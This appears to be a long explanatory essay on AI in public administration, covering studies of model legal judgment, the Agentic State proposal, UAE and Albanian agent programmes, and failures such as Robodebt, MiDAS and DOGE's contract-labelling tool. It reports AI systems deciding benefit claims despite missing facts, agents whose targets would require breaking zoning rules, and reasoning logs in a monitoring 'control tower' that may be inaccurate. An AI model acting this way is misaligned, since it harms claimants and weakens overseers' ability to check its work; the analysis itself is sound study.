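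Models have done badly on other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average they got 72% of the facts right but scored below 40% for legal reasoning. Judges who read the answers found "cardinal errors" of legal logic. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in one area of law carries over to another.

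Models can also be much less consistent when they have no rule to apply. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked two small models to rank homeless households in St. Louis by need. Because the records were confidential, they could use only models that ran on their own computers. They ran each model twice on the same households and measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the official vulnerability scores.

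A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model may change its ranking from one run to the next. Its preferences may also be circular within a single run, putting household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. A household's place in the queue then depends on how the software breaks the circle. Of the three models tested, Llama was best at avoiding circular preferences and Qwen gave the most stable rankings. An agency that tested for only one of these problems could therefore choose a model that was poor on the other.

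### Deciding before the facts are in

Benefit officials spend much of their time finding out what happened, and they must know when they have enough information to decide. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill. Colorado's labour department gave the researchers its training materials for unemployment benefit officials. The researchers wrote 250 questions and removed crucial facts from 56% of them. In those cases, the correct response was to ask for more information.

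The researchers gave each system the relevant law and official guidance. They tested the systems first with a standard request, then with explicit instructions to withhold a decision if a crucial fact was missing.

| System | Complete cases, standard request | Missing facts, standard request | Complete cases, explicit instructions | Missing facts, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
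| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

With the standard request, the systems did well on complete files but nearly always decided incomplete ones too. The average score on incomplete files was 15%, including a fourth system, Google's NotebookLM. The instructions helped, but they made GPT 5.2 so cautious that it decided fewer complete cases correctly.

The researchers got better results when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list everything the law required, compare each item with the facts, and review the comparison before deciding. This raised its accuracy to 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. The failure therefore depended on how the researchers set up the task as well as on the model, and an agency could reduce it a good deal. The model still got 11 in every 100 cases wrong. The study has no score for human officials on the same questions, so we can't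 tell from it whether they would have done better. Real files are also messier, since people contradict one another as well as leaving things out.

Whether a system wrongly refuses or wrongly approves claims matters as much as how often it makes mistakes. With the standard request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The other systems had a different mix of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. An agency that chose a supplier on price could therefore end up with a policy of refusing doubtful claims that nobody had decided on.

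### The same number of mistakes, differently distributed

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. That makes 2,000 wrong decisions, whether officials or machines make them. If 100 officials each handle 1,000 claims, each makes about 20 mistakes. One misreads a payslip, another loses a letter, and a third dislikes a claimant's manner, so the people affected have little in common.

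If a single AI model decides all the claims, the 2,000 mistakes may have one cause, a problem called correlated error. For example, the model might treat a one-off payment of overdue wages as regular monthly income and refuse everyone who received one. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is 100% for these people and zero for everyone else. A victim who applies again next month or moves to another town will meet the same mistake, whereas human officials would probably give her a different answer.

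A second decision also corrects fewer mistakes when the same model makes it. Suppose all 2,000 victims ask for a new decision. If a second official makes mistakes independently of the first, also at a rate of 2%, only about 40 of the victims will lose again. Running the same model again may repeat all 2,000 mistakes. In practice, more than 40 would lose to a second official, because officials share training and guidance and some cases are difficult for everyone, but the second official is unlikely to repeat every mistake.

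Using a different model for the second look would help only if it made different mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Three models from different companies graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed on which of three set-ups produced the best work, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The human graders also disagreed with one another, especially about how comprehensive the answers were, so the models' errors are not the only reason for the low correlations. Even so, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views independently.

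Correlated errors can be easier to diagnose and correct than unrelated ones. A random audit of 500 claims would find about ten mistakes whether officials or the model had decided them. The model's mistakes would all involve overdue wages, while the officials' would look unrelated. Once an auditor or a court noticed the pattern, the agency could correct the instruction and reopen every affected claim. It could not retrain 100 officials so quickly, or easily find the 2,000 people they had wronged.

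But someone has to check the model's decisions to find its mistakes. With 100 officials, a manager can notice that one refuses twice as many claims as her colleagues. A manager has no such comparison for a single model, and its refusals may look normal because it has always refused the same people. If those people rarely appeal, the mistake could last for years. A model can also make all 2,000 mistakes in an afternoon, before the first complaint arrives.

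### Should an agency have only one temperament?

Even a model that made no legal mistakes would tend towards leniency or severity in doubtful cases. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that we should often compare an AI system in public administration to a street-level bureaucrat instead of treating it as a neutral tool. We can then ask about its moral disposition, meaning how it tends to respond to the people whose cases it handles. In her view, such systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and using them can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform.

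In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) names three pathologies of front-line work: the indifferent official, the enforcer and the caregiver. An office with some of each has a kind of balance, because a colleague inclined to help may notice a hardship that an indifferent official overlooks, and one inclined to enforce may catch a fraud that the helper misses. If the agency replaces them all with copies of one model, the copies are likely to judge a case the same way.

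People with unusual circumstances have the most to lose when machines judge cases. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that algorithmic tools work from statistical regularities, so they mishandle atypical cases and weaken citizens' claims to individual consideration. Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that language models can have a similar weakness for a different reason, because the models they tested tended to ignore justice when told to apply the law.

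The case for uniformity is also strong. Officials with different temperaments may balance one another across an agency's cases, but each applicant usually meets only one of them. A refugee who appears before the harshest judge in San Francisco gains nothing from a more generous judge in the same court. Personal judgment also allowed the Dutch grants officials to give girls less money because the girls could sew.

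The sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument for a bureaucracy that strictly follows its rules. According to a summary by 4TU, an association of Dutch technical universities, he expected such a bureaucracy to produce predictable output, distribute public resources fairly, and better protect its officials against corruption. An AI model seems to suit this ideal because it has no relatives to favour and cannot take cash bribes. But corruption could shift to other parts of the process. Whoever writes the model's instructions can favour a whole class of applicants at once, and applicants can share phrases that seem to get applications approved.

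Whether uniformity is an improvement depends on why the officials' decisions differ. If two people in the same circumstances get different answers because they met different officials, a uniform system would treat them more fairly. But if the answers differ because one official noticed a relevant fact, making them uniform would be a loss. Vredenburgh's objection is therefore strongest when the decision depends on noticing a fact that nobody thought to put on the form, and weakest in routine cases where the file is complete and reliable.

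An agency could also choose the model's general leanings, for example by telling it to favour the applicant when the evidence is evenly balanced. The choice would then be public and the same for everyone, instead of depending on which official handled the case. Posner is still reluctant to let a model settle the closest cases, and said in his lecture that he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it". His concern is who should answer for a choice that could reasonably go either way, and greater accuracy would not remove it.

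## What do supporters of AI-run government propose, and who is trying it?

Posner would keep a person for the closest cases. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), the fullest plan for AI-run government, also reserves hard cases for people, but it would hand most of the rest to AI, from building permits to the first response to a disaster. It compares this change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has since set out to move half of its federal government to AI agents, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

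### A target instead of a procedure

Ilves and colleagues start with the office work that rule-based systems never automated. Deciding whether someone is eligible or should get an exception takes judgment, and the relevant facts are often in scanned letters, old databases and case notes. An AI agent can read this material as it is, and can also put together help that no designer planned. Their example is a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home, has no secure housing and needs urgent care. At present, she has to deal with several offices on her own.

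Officials would give the agent a result to achieve instead of steps to follow. It would break the goal into tasks, collect the information, track its progress and change its approach if it fell short. The authors suggest targets such as these:

- Approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards.
- Issue business licences in real time, as part of cutting the time it takes to set up a business by 75%.
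- Process routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy and explain the decisions in plain language.

The permit agent would process applications up to the draft permit, while the benefits agent would decide claims. Officials would set the targets, oversee high-value decisions and handle the complex or novel cases that the agents passed to them.

How officials word a target can determine whether an agent has to break the rules to meet it. Suppose a city receives 1,000 permit applications and 850 of them comply with the zoning rules. An agent told to approve 90% can meet the target only by approving 50 buildings that break the rules. If the city had asked it to decide 90% of applications within ten days, it could refuse those 50 and still meet the target. The proposal also calls for strict enforcement, but an agent with the approval target could not follow both instructions. It would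 have to choose between them, which is more discretion than most permit clerks have.

The benefits target would allow an agency with 100,000 routine claims a year to get up to 3,000 of them wrong. That would still be an improvement if officials get more than 3,000 of the same claims wrong.

The plan also relies on agents to identify the cases they should refer to an official. The systems that Afane and colleagues tested usually decided claims even when information was missing, if they were given a standard request. An agent that did the same would close many of the cases that most needed an official, and nobody would know that it should have referred them.

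### Emergencies and laws

Ilves and colleagues want AI agents to launch "machine-speed actions" in a crisis, before people have time to react. An agent might raise the alert level, send out repair teams, answer calls for help and issue the first public statements, while a human monitors it and can step in. They point out that software already responds this way to denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic.

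That precedent supports only part of the proposal. A technician can quickly unblock a wrongly blocked address, and the Maeslant barrier closes at a water level that people chose in advance. But an agent that sends the only available repair team to the wrong district has made a judgment that nobody specified in advance, and the team may lose hours. The paper itself warns that agents from different organisations could work at cross-purposes, and it asks how to stop automated defences from misreading an ambiguous signal and making a crisis worse.

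Their most radical proposal is that legislators set broad goals and agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds, with little or no human involvement. For example, a city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health at the lowest total cost, and the agent would negotiate with agents representing private companies.

This would ease Hart's difficulty, because nobody would have to fix the rule before the facts were known. But people need to know what a rule requires before they can obey it, and that is harder to know when the rule keeps changing. The cheapest way to clean the air might also put most of the burden on people who drive old vans. Elected councillors who made that choice would have to defend it to the drivers. The paper suggests safeguards, including a log of each agent's reasoning, a responsible person or institution for every agent, and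 a way for people to contest or override high-risk decisions.

### Should people have to pay for a human?

Ilves and colleagues leave open when human approval stops being a safeguard and becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether officials in some fields should have to justify requiring it. Making officials justify it would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a government has to justify removing human approval.

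They also ask whether the "right to a human" should be absolute. A government could make people who request a human review wait longer or pay a fee, so that heavy use did not make the automated system unworkable. The worry is reasonable, because if an agency has enough officials for 5,000 reviews a year and 20,000 people request one, the queue grows by 15,000 a year, and those with the strongest cases wait along with everyone else.

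But a charge would deter the poorest claimants first, and a tenant could lose her home during a longer wait. People with unusual circumstances often have the best reason to ask for an official, because AI systems seem to handle their cases worst. Refunding the charge to anyone who wins would help only those who can afford to pay it upfront.

The paper offers a vision but very little evidence that it would work. It describes itself as a starting point, acknowledges that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment, and largely leaves out AI safety and ethics. It also doesn't settle when an agent's output counts as a legitimate public act, which is partly a legal question.

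Ilves and Kilian presented a second paper at a summit in Tallinn on 9 October 2025. It covers twelve functions of government, up from ten in the first paper, and had more than 20 contributors, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, a news report on the launch. One contributor was Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first vice prime minister. Defense One (2025) quotes him as saying that Ukraine was moving towards a model in which people could get a result from the state with a single request or voice message.

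### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, gave the government two years to convert half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM (*Under directives of UAE President and in world first*, 2026). He wrote in a post that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (reproduced in The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026).

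The plan closely resembles the one Ilves and colleagues proposed, and Ilves addressed a government retreat on it in Abu Dhabi on 20 May, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). The government launched its first four agents at the retreat. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes their tasks, which the table lists alongside those of Mira, a public assistant the government unveiled in November.

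| System | Stage | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Launched May 2026 | Helps procurement teams buy goods and services faster |
| Tax auditing agent | Launched May 2026 | Improves data checks and tax reviews |
| Customer happiness agent | Launched May 2026 | Finds information for staff who serve the public |
| Technical support agent | Launched May 2026 | Manages IT services and helps technicians solve faults |
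| Mira | Planned from March 2027 | Finds the right service, submits the request and follows it up |

As described, the first agents mostly help staff, and none is said to have the power to award a contract, settle a tax bill or refuse a benefit. In WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026), the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said his ministry had about 140 other agentic assistants in use by May. He compared agentic AI to an extra team member who does the tasks you assign.

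Mira will do more by itself. A resident could ask it in everyday language to renew a passport, and it would complete the steps and track the application. It may first ask the resident to confirm details, and the relevant authority will still have to step in for some procedures, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). Officials expect all government services to be on the platform before the end of 2027. But Mira could submit and track every residency application in the country while officials, or fixed rules, still decided who could stay.

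### Who leads and who decides?

Official descriptions of the programme differ on AI's role. In August, organisers of a workshop on using agents for policy and strategy gave its core principle as "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The full strategy, which the Cabinet approved on 25 November, aims to move 50% of operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

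These phrases could describe very different governments. If an official reads an agent's summary and signs each permit, AI supports the decision and a human leads. If a minister sets a target and agents decide every permit, a human arguably still leads, but only from over the loop. The prime minister's April statement that AI decides and executes fits only the second arrangement.

The government's Arabic term for agentic AI, used in Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يشهد الإعلان عن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء المنظومة الوطنية*, literally means "assistant artificial intelligence". In the same announcement, from late November, Dubai's crown prince said the aim was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work, which suggests that much of the programme was still being tested.

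The 50% target is therefore a poor measure of how much authority the government has delegated. The government could reach it without letting machines make any new decisions, by having agents draft a letter or find a document in half of its procedures. It could also fall well short of 50% and still let agents decide thousands of cases alone.

Some of the other targets are hard to interpret. The November strategy calls for operations and strategy-making to take at least 50% less time, and for the quality and accuracy of government outputs to improve by 90%. In May, Al Gergawi had presented a target to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%. Taken literally, a 100% improvement would double the accuracy of decisions, which is possible only if officials now get at least half of them wrong. If he meant eliminating every error, no system discussed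 so far comes close to doing that.

### The control tower

The government has built what it calls a control tower to monitor its agents. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that every federal agent must connect to the tower, which records each action and the reasoning the agent produced. AI systems and people continuously audit the records to check that agents stay within their authority.

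A complete record of actions would be valuable to an auditor. The record of reasoning deserves less trust, because Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations can be inaccurate. Recording an action doesn't prevent it, so the protection the tower gives depends on how quickly an auditor can notice a bad payment and stop the next one.

Al Olama also said that the government had mapped its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. It was not considering the other 30%, where the risk of a mistake was too high. This is a sensible way to choose, because it starts from the harm an error could do. It also makes the target more demanding, because if the government takes its 50% only from that 70%, it must convert about five in every seven of those services within two years.

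The timetable may conflict with the safety check. Under the April announcement, the government assesses ministers and heads of agencies partly on how fast they adopt the new system, so a minister who says a service isn't ready may damage her rating. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reported in June that two central bodies have set themselves a higher target of 75%.

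Outside specialists have doubted the plan's speed more than its aim. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC said the country had most of the computing capacity it needed, but that redesigning workflows and policies would take years. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, thought the 50% target was achievable if it meant services that AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He expected concerns about trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

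The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* raises similar concerns about accountability, transparency and human oversight. These concerns are more serious in the UAE because the national assembly, the Federal National Council, is mainly advisory and the rulers appoint half its members. This helps the government redesign its services quickly, but it also leaves fewer independent people who can challenge a bad design.

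### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Corruption has long been a problem in Albania and an obstacle to its bid to join the European Union.

Diella had begun in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. Its authority over tenders was still a plan when Rama announced it, and he did not explain what human oversight there would be. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician held the formal power.

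That October, Rama also said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. The assistants would do clerical and advisory work, taking notes on debates and briefing members who had missed them.

In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella, but they expose a weakness in Rama's argument. An official who wants a particular company to win can write the specification so that only that company qualifies, and an AI system that compares the bids fairly will then choose it.

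## What went wrong when governments let software decide alone?

The agents in the UAE and Albania are too new to have much of a record. Australia and the US state of Michigan let software make final decisions about debts and benefits years earlier, and inquiries, auditors and courts have since examined the results. In 2025, a cost-cutting team in Washington used a language model to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without.

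### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began a scheme to find people who had reported too little. The scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt, compared people's reports, going back to 2010–11, with the tax office's records. Those records mostly gave a yearly total from each employer and did not show when the person had earned it, so the department used income averaging, which spreads the total evenly over the year.

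Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and draws a benefit, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She reports everything correctly. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | Nothing | A$2,000 each |
| What she claimed | A benefit | Nothing |
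| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |
| What the system infers | A$13,000 of undeclared income | Nothing, because she was not on benefits |

Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would then reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$5,850 for a recipient who owes nothing.

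Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the later Royal Commission, found that almost no recipients with earnings did so, according to ANU Reporter. He pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the method worked especially badly for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Officials had used averages before, but usually as a last resort, after a compliance officer had asked the employer for payroll records. These enquiries were slow, and staff handled about 20,000 cases a year. From July 2016, software compared the figures, sent the letters (up to about 20,000 a week) and calculated the debts. People had to enter their old earnings online. If they did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the software used the average.

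The law required the government to prove that a person owed money, but the scheme shifted that burden to the person, who sometimes had to disprove a debt tied to a job she had left six years earlier. Many debts also carried a 10% recovery fee, and the department passed some of them to private debt collectors.

The scheme ran for about four and a half years and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves while facing these debts.

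Officials had reason to doubt the method from the start. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that using averages to raise debts did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following year left out this advice. Newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, and that March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level benefits decisions, so the ruling helped only one person and the scheme continued.

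In 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it to zero before the court could rule on the method. In November 2019, almost five years after the legal advice, a second challenger, Deanna Amato, won a declaration that her debt was unlawful. Correcting complaints one by one had protected the scheme, because the cases of the people who fought hardest ended without a ruling on the method.

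In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). That year it also settled a class action in a deal valued at A$1.2 billion, which consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts and included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

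The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in its July 2023 report that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful (summarised in Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Holmes had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became policy, but she wrote in the preface that she was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers the investigation. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Robodebt Royal Commission, 2023) makes 57 recommendations, including legal reform of automated decisions.

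The Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. It does explain the scale of the harm, but having a person sign each letter would not have been enough to prevent it, because staff who processed cases by hand in the scheme's first year also used averages. The useful human step was asking the employer, which would have shown that the woman in the example had started work halfway through the year.

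### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what claimants and their employers had reported. When the two accounts differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, or if her answers failed the system's test, MiDAS automatically recorded a finding of fraud.

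Reported figures can differ for many innocent reasons. An employer may enter a bonus in the wrong week, or a claimant may misunderstand a question. Fraud requires intent, and an examiner would normally have looked for evidence of it. MiDAS treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of fraud, although it often sent the questionnaire to online accounts that claimants had stopped using when their benefits ended. Lawyers for the claimants also objected that the agency spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread yearly earnings.

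The agency could demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times that amount, charge interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. It could demand US$15,000, before interest, from a person who had received US$3,000. Many people first learned of the accusation when their tax refund failed to arrive. Michigan's auditor general later found that the agency had left most calls to its help line unanswered.

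Claimants and their lawyers exposed the errors. They sued the agency in federal court in April 2015. Law professors and students at the University of Michigan, who represented many of the accused, complained to the US Department of Labor. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that summer, after almost two years.

By December 2016, the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the automatic fraud findings and reversed 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93% by its own assessment. That rate applies only to the fraud findings it reviewed, not to all claims MiDAS handled, most of which never led to an accusation.

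The error rate fell somewhat as the review went on. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), the technology writer Robert Charette reports final error rates of 85% for about 40,000 automatic findings and 44% for about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. Together, that is roughly 44,000 wrong accusations. Staff may have handled easier cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much their involvement reduced errors. But 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is another warning against assuming that an official's involvement is enough.

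Repairing the harm took far longer than causing it. The agency had demanded almost US$20,000 from Grant Bauserman, a retired worker, and seized his tax refunds before it withdrew the finding. He sued in September 2015. The state argued first that he had sued too late, and then that he could not claim damages at all. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in July 2022. Michigan agreed that October to pay US$20 million to settle the case, nine years after MiDAS began.

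### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. They get demerits for missed tasks, and those with enough demerits enter a "penalty zone". The first failure in that zone costs them a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

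Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required cancellation of benefits after a third failure without such an excuse. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so the official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The government's example was a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

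Nobody changed the software, so the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered whether the payment should be cancelled. An official took part in every case, but the program cancelled the payment before the official could use the discretion that the law had given them.

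The mistake began with two teams in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy. The policy team assumed that the lawyers drafting the change knew how the automatic process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Both believed that the amendment merely described existing practice. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. The agencies met four days later, and DEWR repeated that it intended no change to the process. The Ombudsman saw no record that Services Australia pursued the matter further.

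Quality checks also missed the error. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, which it did. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but its checkers also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The Ombudsman doubted that either agency's checks could have found the problem.

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on something else noticed the problem seventeen months later, in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing it, and briefed the Ombudsman that November. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September 2023, but thought the department should have acted soon after the draft arrived. In his view, DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers.

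There were far fewer victims than under Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people over 27 months, or about 36 decisions a month. The low number may be one reason nobody spotted them. The people affected had little to fall back on, since the ordinary payment was already below estimates of the poverty line. Of these people, 46% were First Nations, compared with 16% of those using the employment service, and 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

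By 1 December 2025 the government had paid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR compensated only people it thought would have kept their payments if an official had exercised the discretion. The others could send in more evidence. The Ombudsman called this unfair because the department was asking people to reconstruct their circumstances, in some cases more than three years after its mistake.

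DEWR had also found five separate software errors in the system by late 2024. The earliest two kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. The consultancy Deloitte completed a review in June 2025 and could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. When Parliament passed the 2022 amendment, it also ordered DEWR's secretary to set rules protecting people who use the digital service, but three years later she had not done so.

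DEWR is now restoring some of the penalties. In its August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR kept the "may" cancellations on hold until it had put safeguards in place. But it planned to resume cancellations for people whose payments the system had suspended and who did not get back in touch within four weeks. These resumed on 26 October. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and several other groups objected that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports the same concerns, including that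 people could be left without money for food or rent.

### A language model reads the contracts

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Australian penalty software all applied conditions written in advance, but the tool that marked Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation had to interpret what it read. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government contracting, built it for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, which he joined in early 2025. The best account is *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), by the news organisation ProPublica, whose reporters obtained the tool's code and a list of its results.

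Lavingia instructed a general-purpose language model from OpenAI to label each contract "munchable" or not. The model was to spare contracts for direct patient care and mark as munchable those several steps removed from care, those concerned with diversity programmes, and those for work that the department's own employees could easily do. All of these categories have unclear boundaries. For example, maintaining a machine that analyses blood samples is some distance from direct patient care, but doctors may depend on the results.

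The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about four pages, and in many contracts the details come later. The model also had no information about the department's staff, so it had no basis for judging whether they could take over the work. An experienced official would have asked for the missing facts, but the model had no way to request them and produced a label anyway.

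Some of the model's errors were easy to spot. It valued about 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, or more than US$37 billion in total, although some were worth only US$35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by price would have noticed the repeated figure, but the model processed each contract separately, so it could not detect the repetition.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had ended at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments and another for blood-sample analysis. ProPublica could not establish in each case whether the label had caused the cancellation. The department said its employees had reviewed the contracts before deciding. Staff told the reporters they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract in a very short written justification.

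People reviewed the tool's labels before cancelling contracts, so the system did not act alone. Most of the marked contracts seem to have survived, which suggests that the review did some good. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But the tool's labels determined which contracts staff had to defend in a hurry, and the error became known within a few months only because reporters obtained the code.

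### Would a system with judgment have done better?

Robodebt and MiDAS had no discretion, so they are poor evidence about the dangers of letting AI use judgment. The Targeted Compliance Framework was almost the opposite of giving AI discretion, because Parliament created a choice and the software removed it. All three are better evidence about oversight. In Michigan, very little oversight would have been enough to reveal the errors. If 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, an official who checked five at random had less than a one in 500,000 chance of finding all five correct.

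Sampling would not have exposed the unlawful Australian cancellations so easily, because an auditor who compared them with the business rules would have found every one correct. Only a comparison with the statute could have revealed the mistake. Oversight therefore has to include somebody who checks whether the rule itself is lawful. We also can't estimate from these cases how often automated decisions go wrong, because Royal Commissions rarely investigate systems that work well.

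Supporters of giving AI systems discretion can reasonably reply that a system able to judge would have noticed the absurd cases. An AI agent reading the file of the woman in the Robodebt example could have seen that she stopped claiming halfway through the year, guessed that she had found a job, and asked her employer for the payroll records. The old procedure had included that step, but it was too slow for the number of cases the government wanted to process. At an hour for each enquiry, 20,000 cases a week would occupy more than 500 officials full time. An agent could do the work cheaply, and the government would no longer face the choice it had in 2016 between checking few people and accusing many.

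It is less certain that a model would actually ask. A yearly total with no dates is an incomplete file, and the systems Afane and colleagues tested usually decided such cases anyway. A more careful method greatly reduced the problem in one model, so a well-designed system might have avoided most of the false debts. But the same department would have written the instructions, and Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that a model told that averaging was the rule would probably have applied it, however unjust the result.

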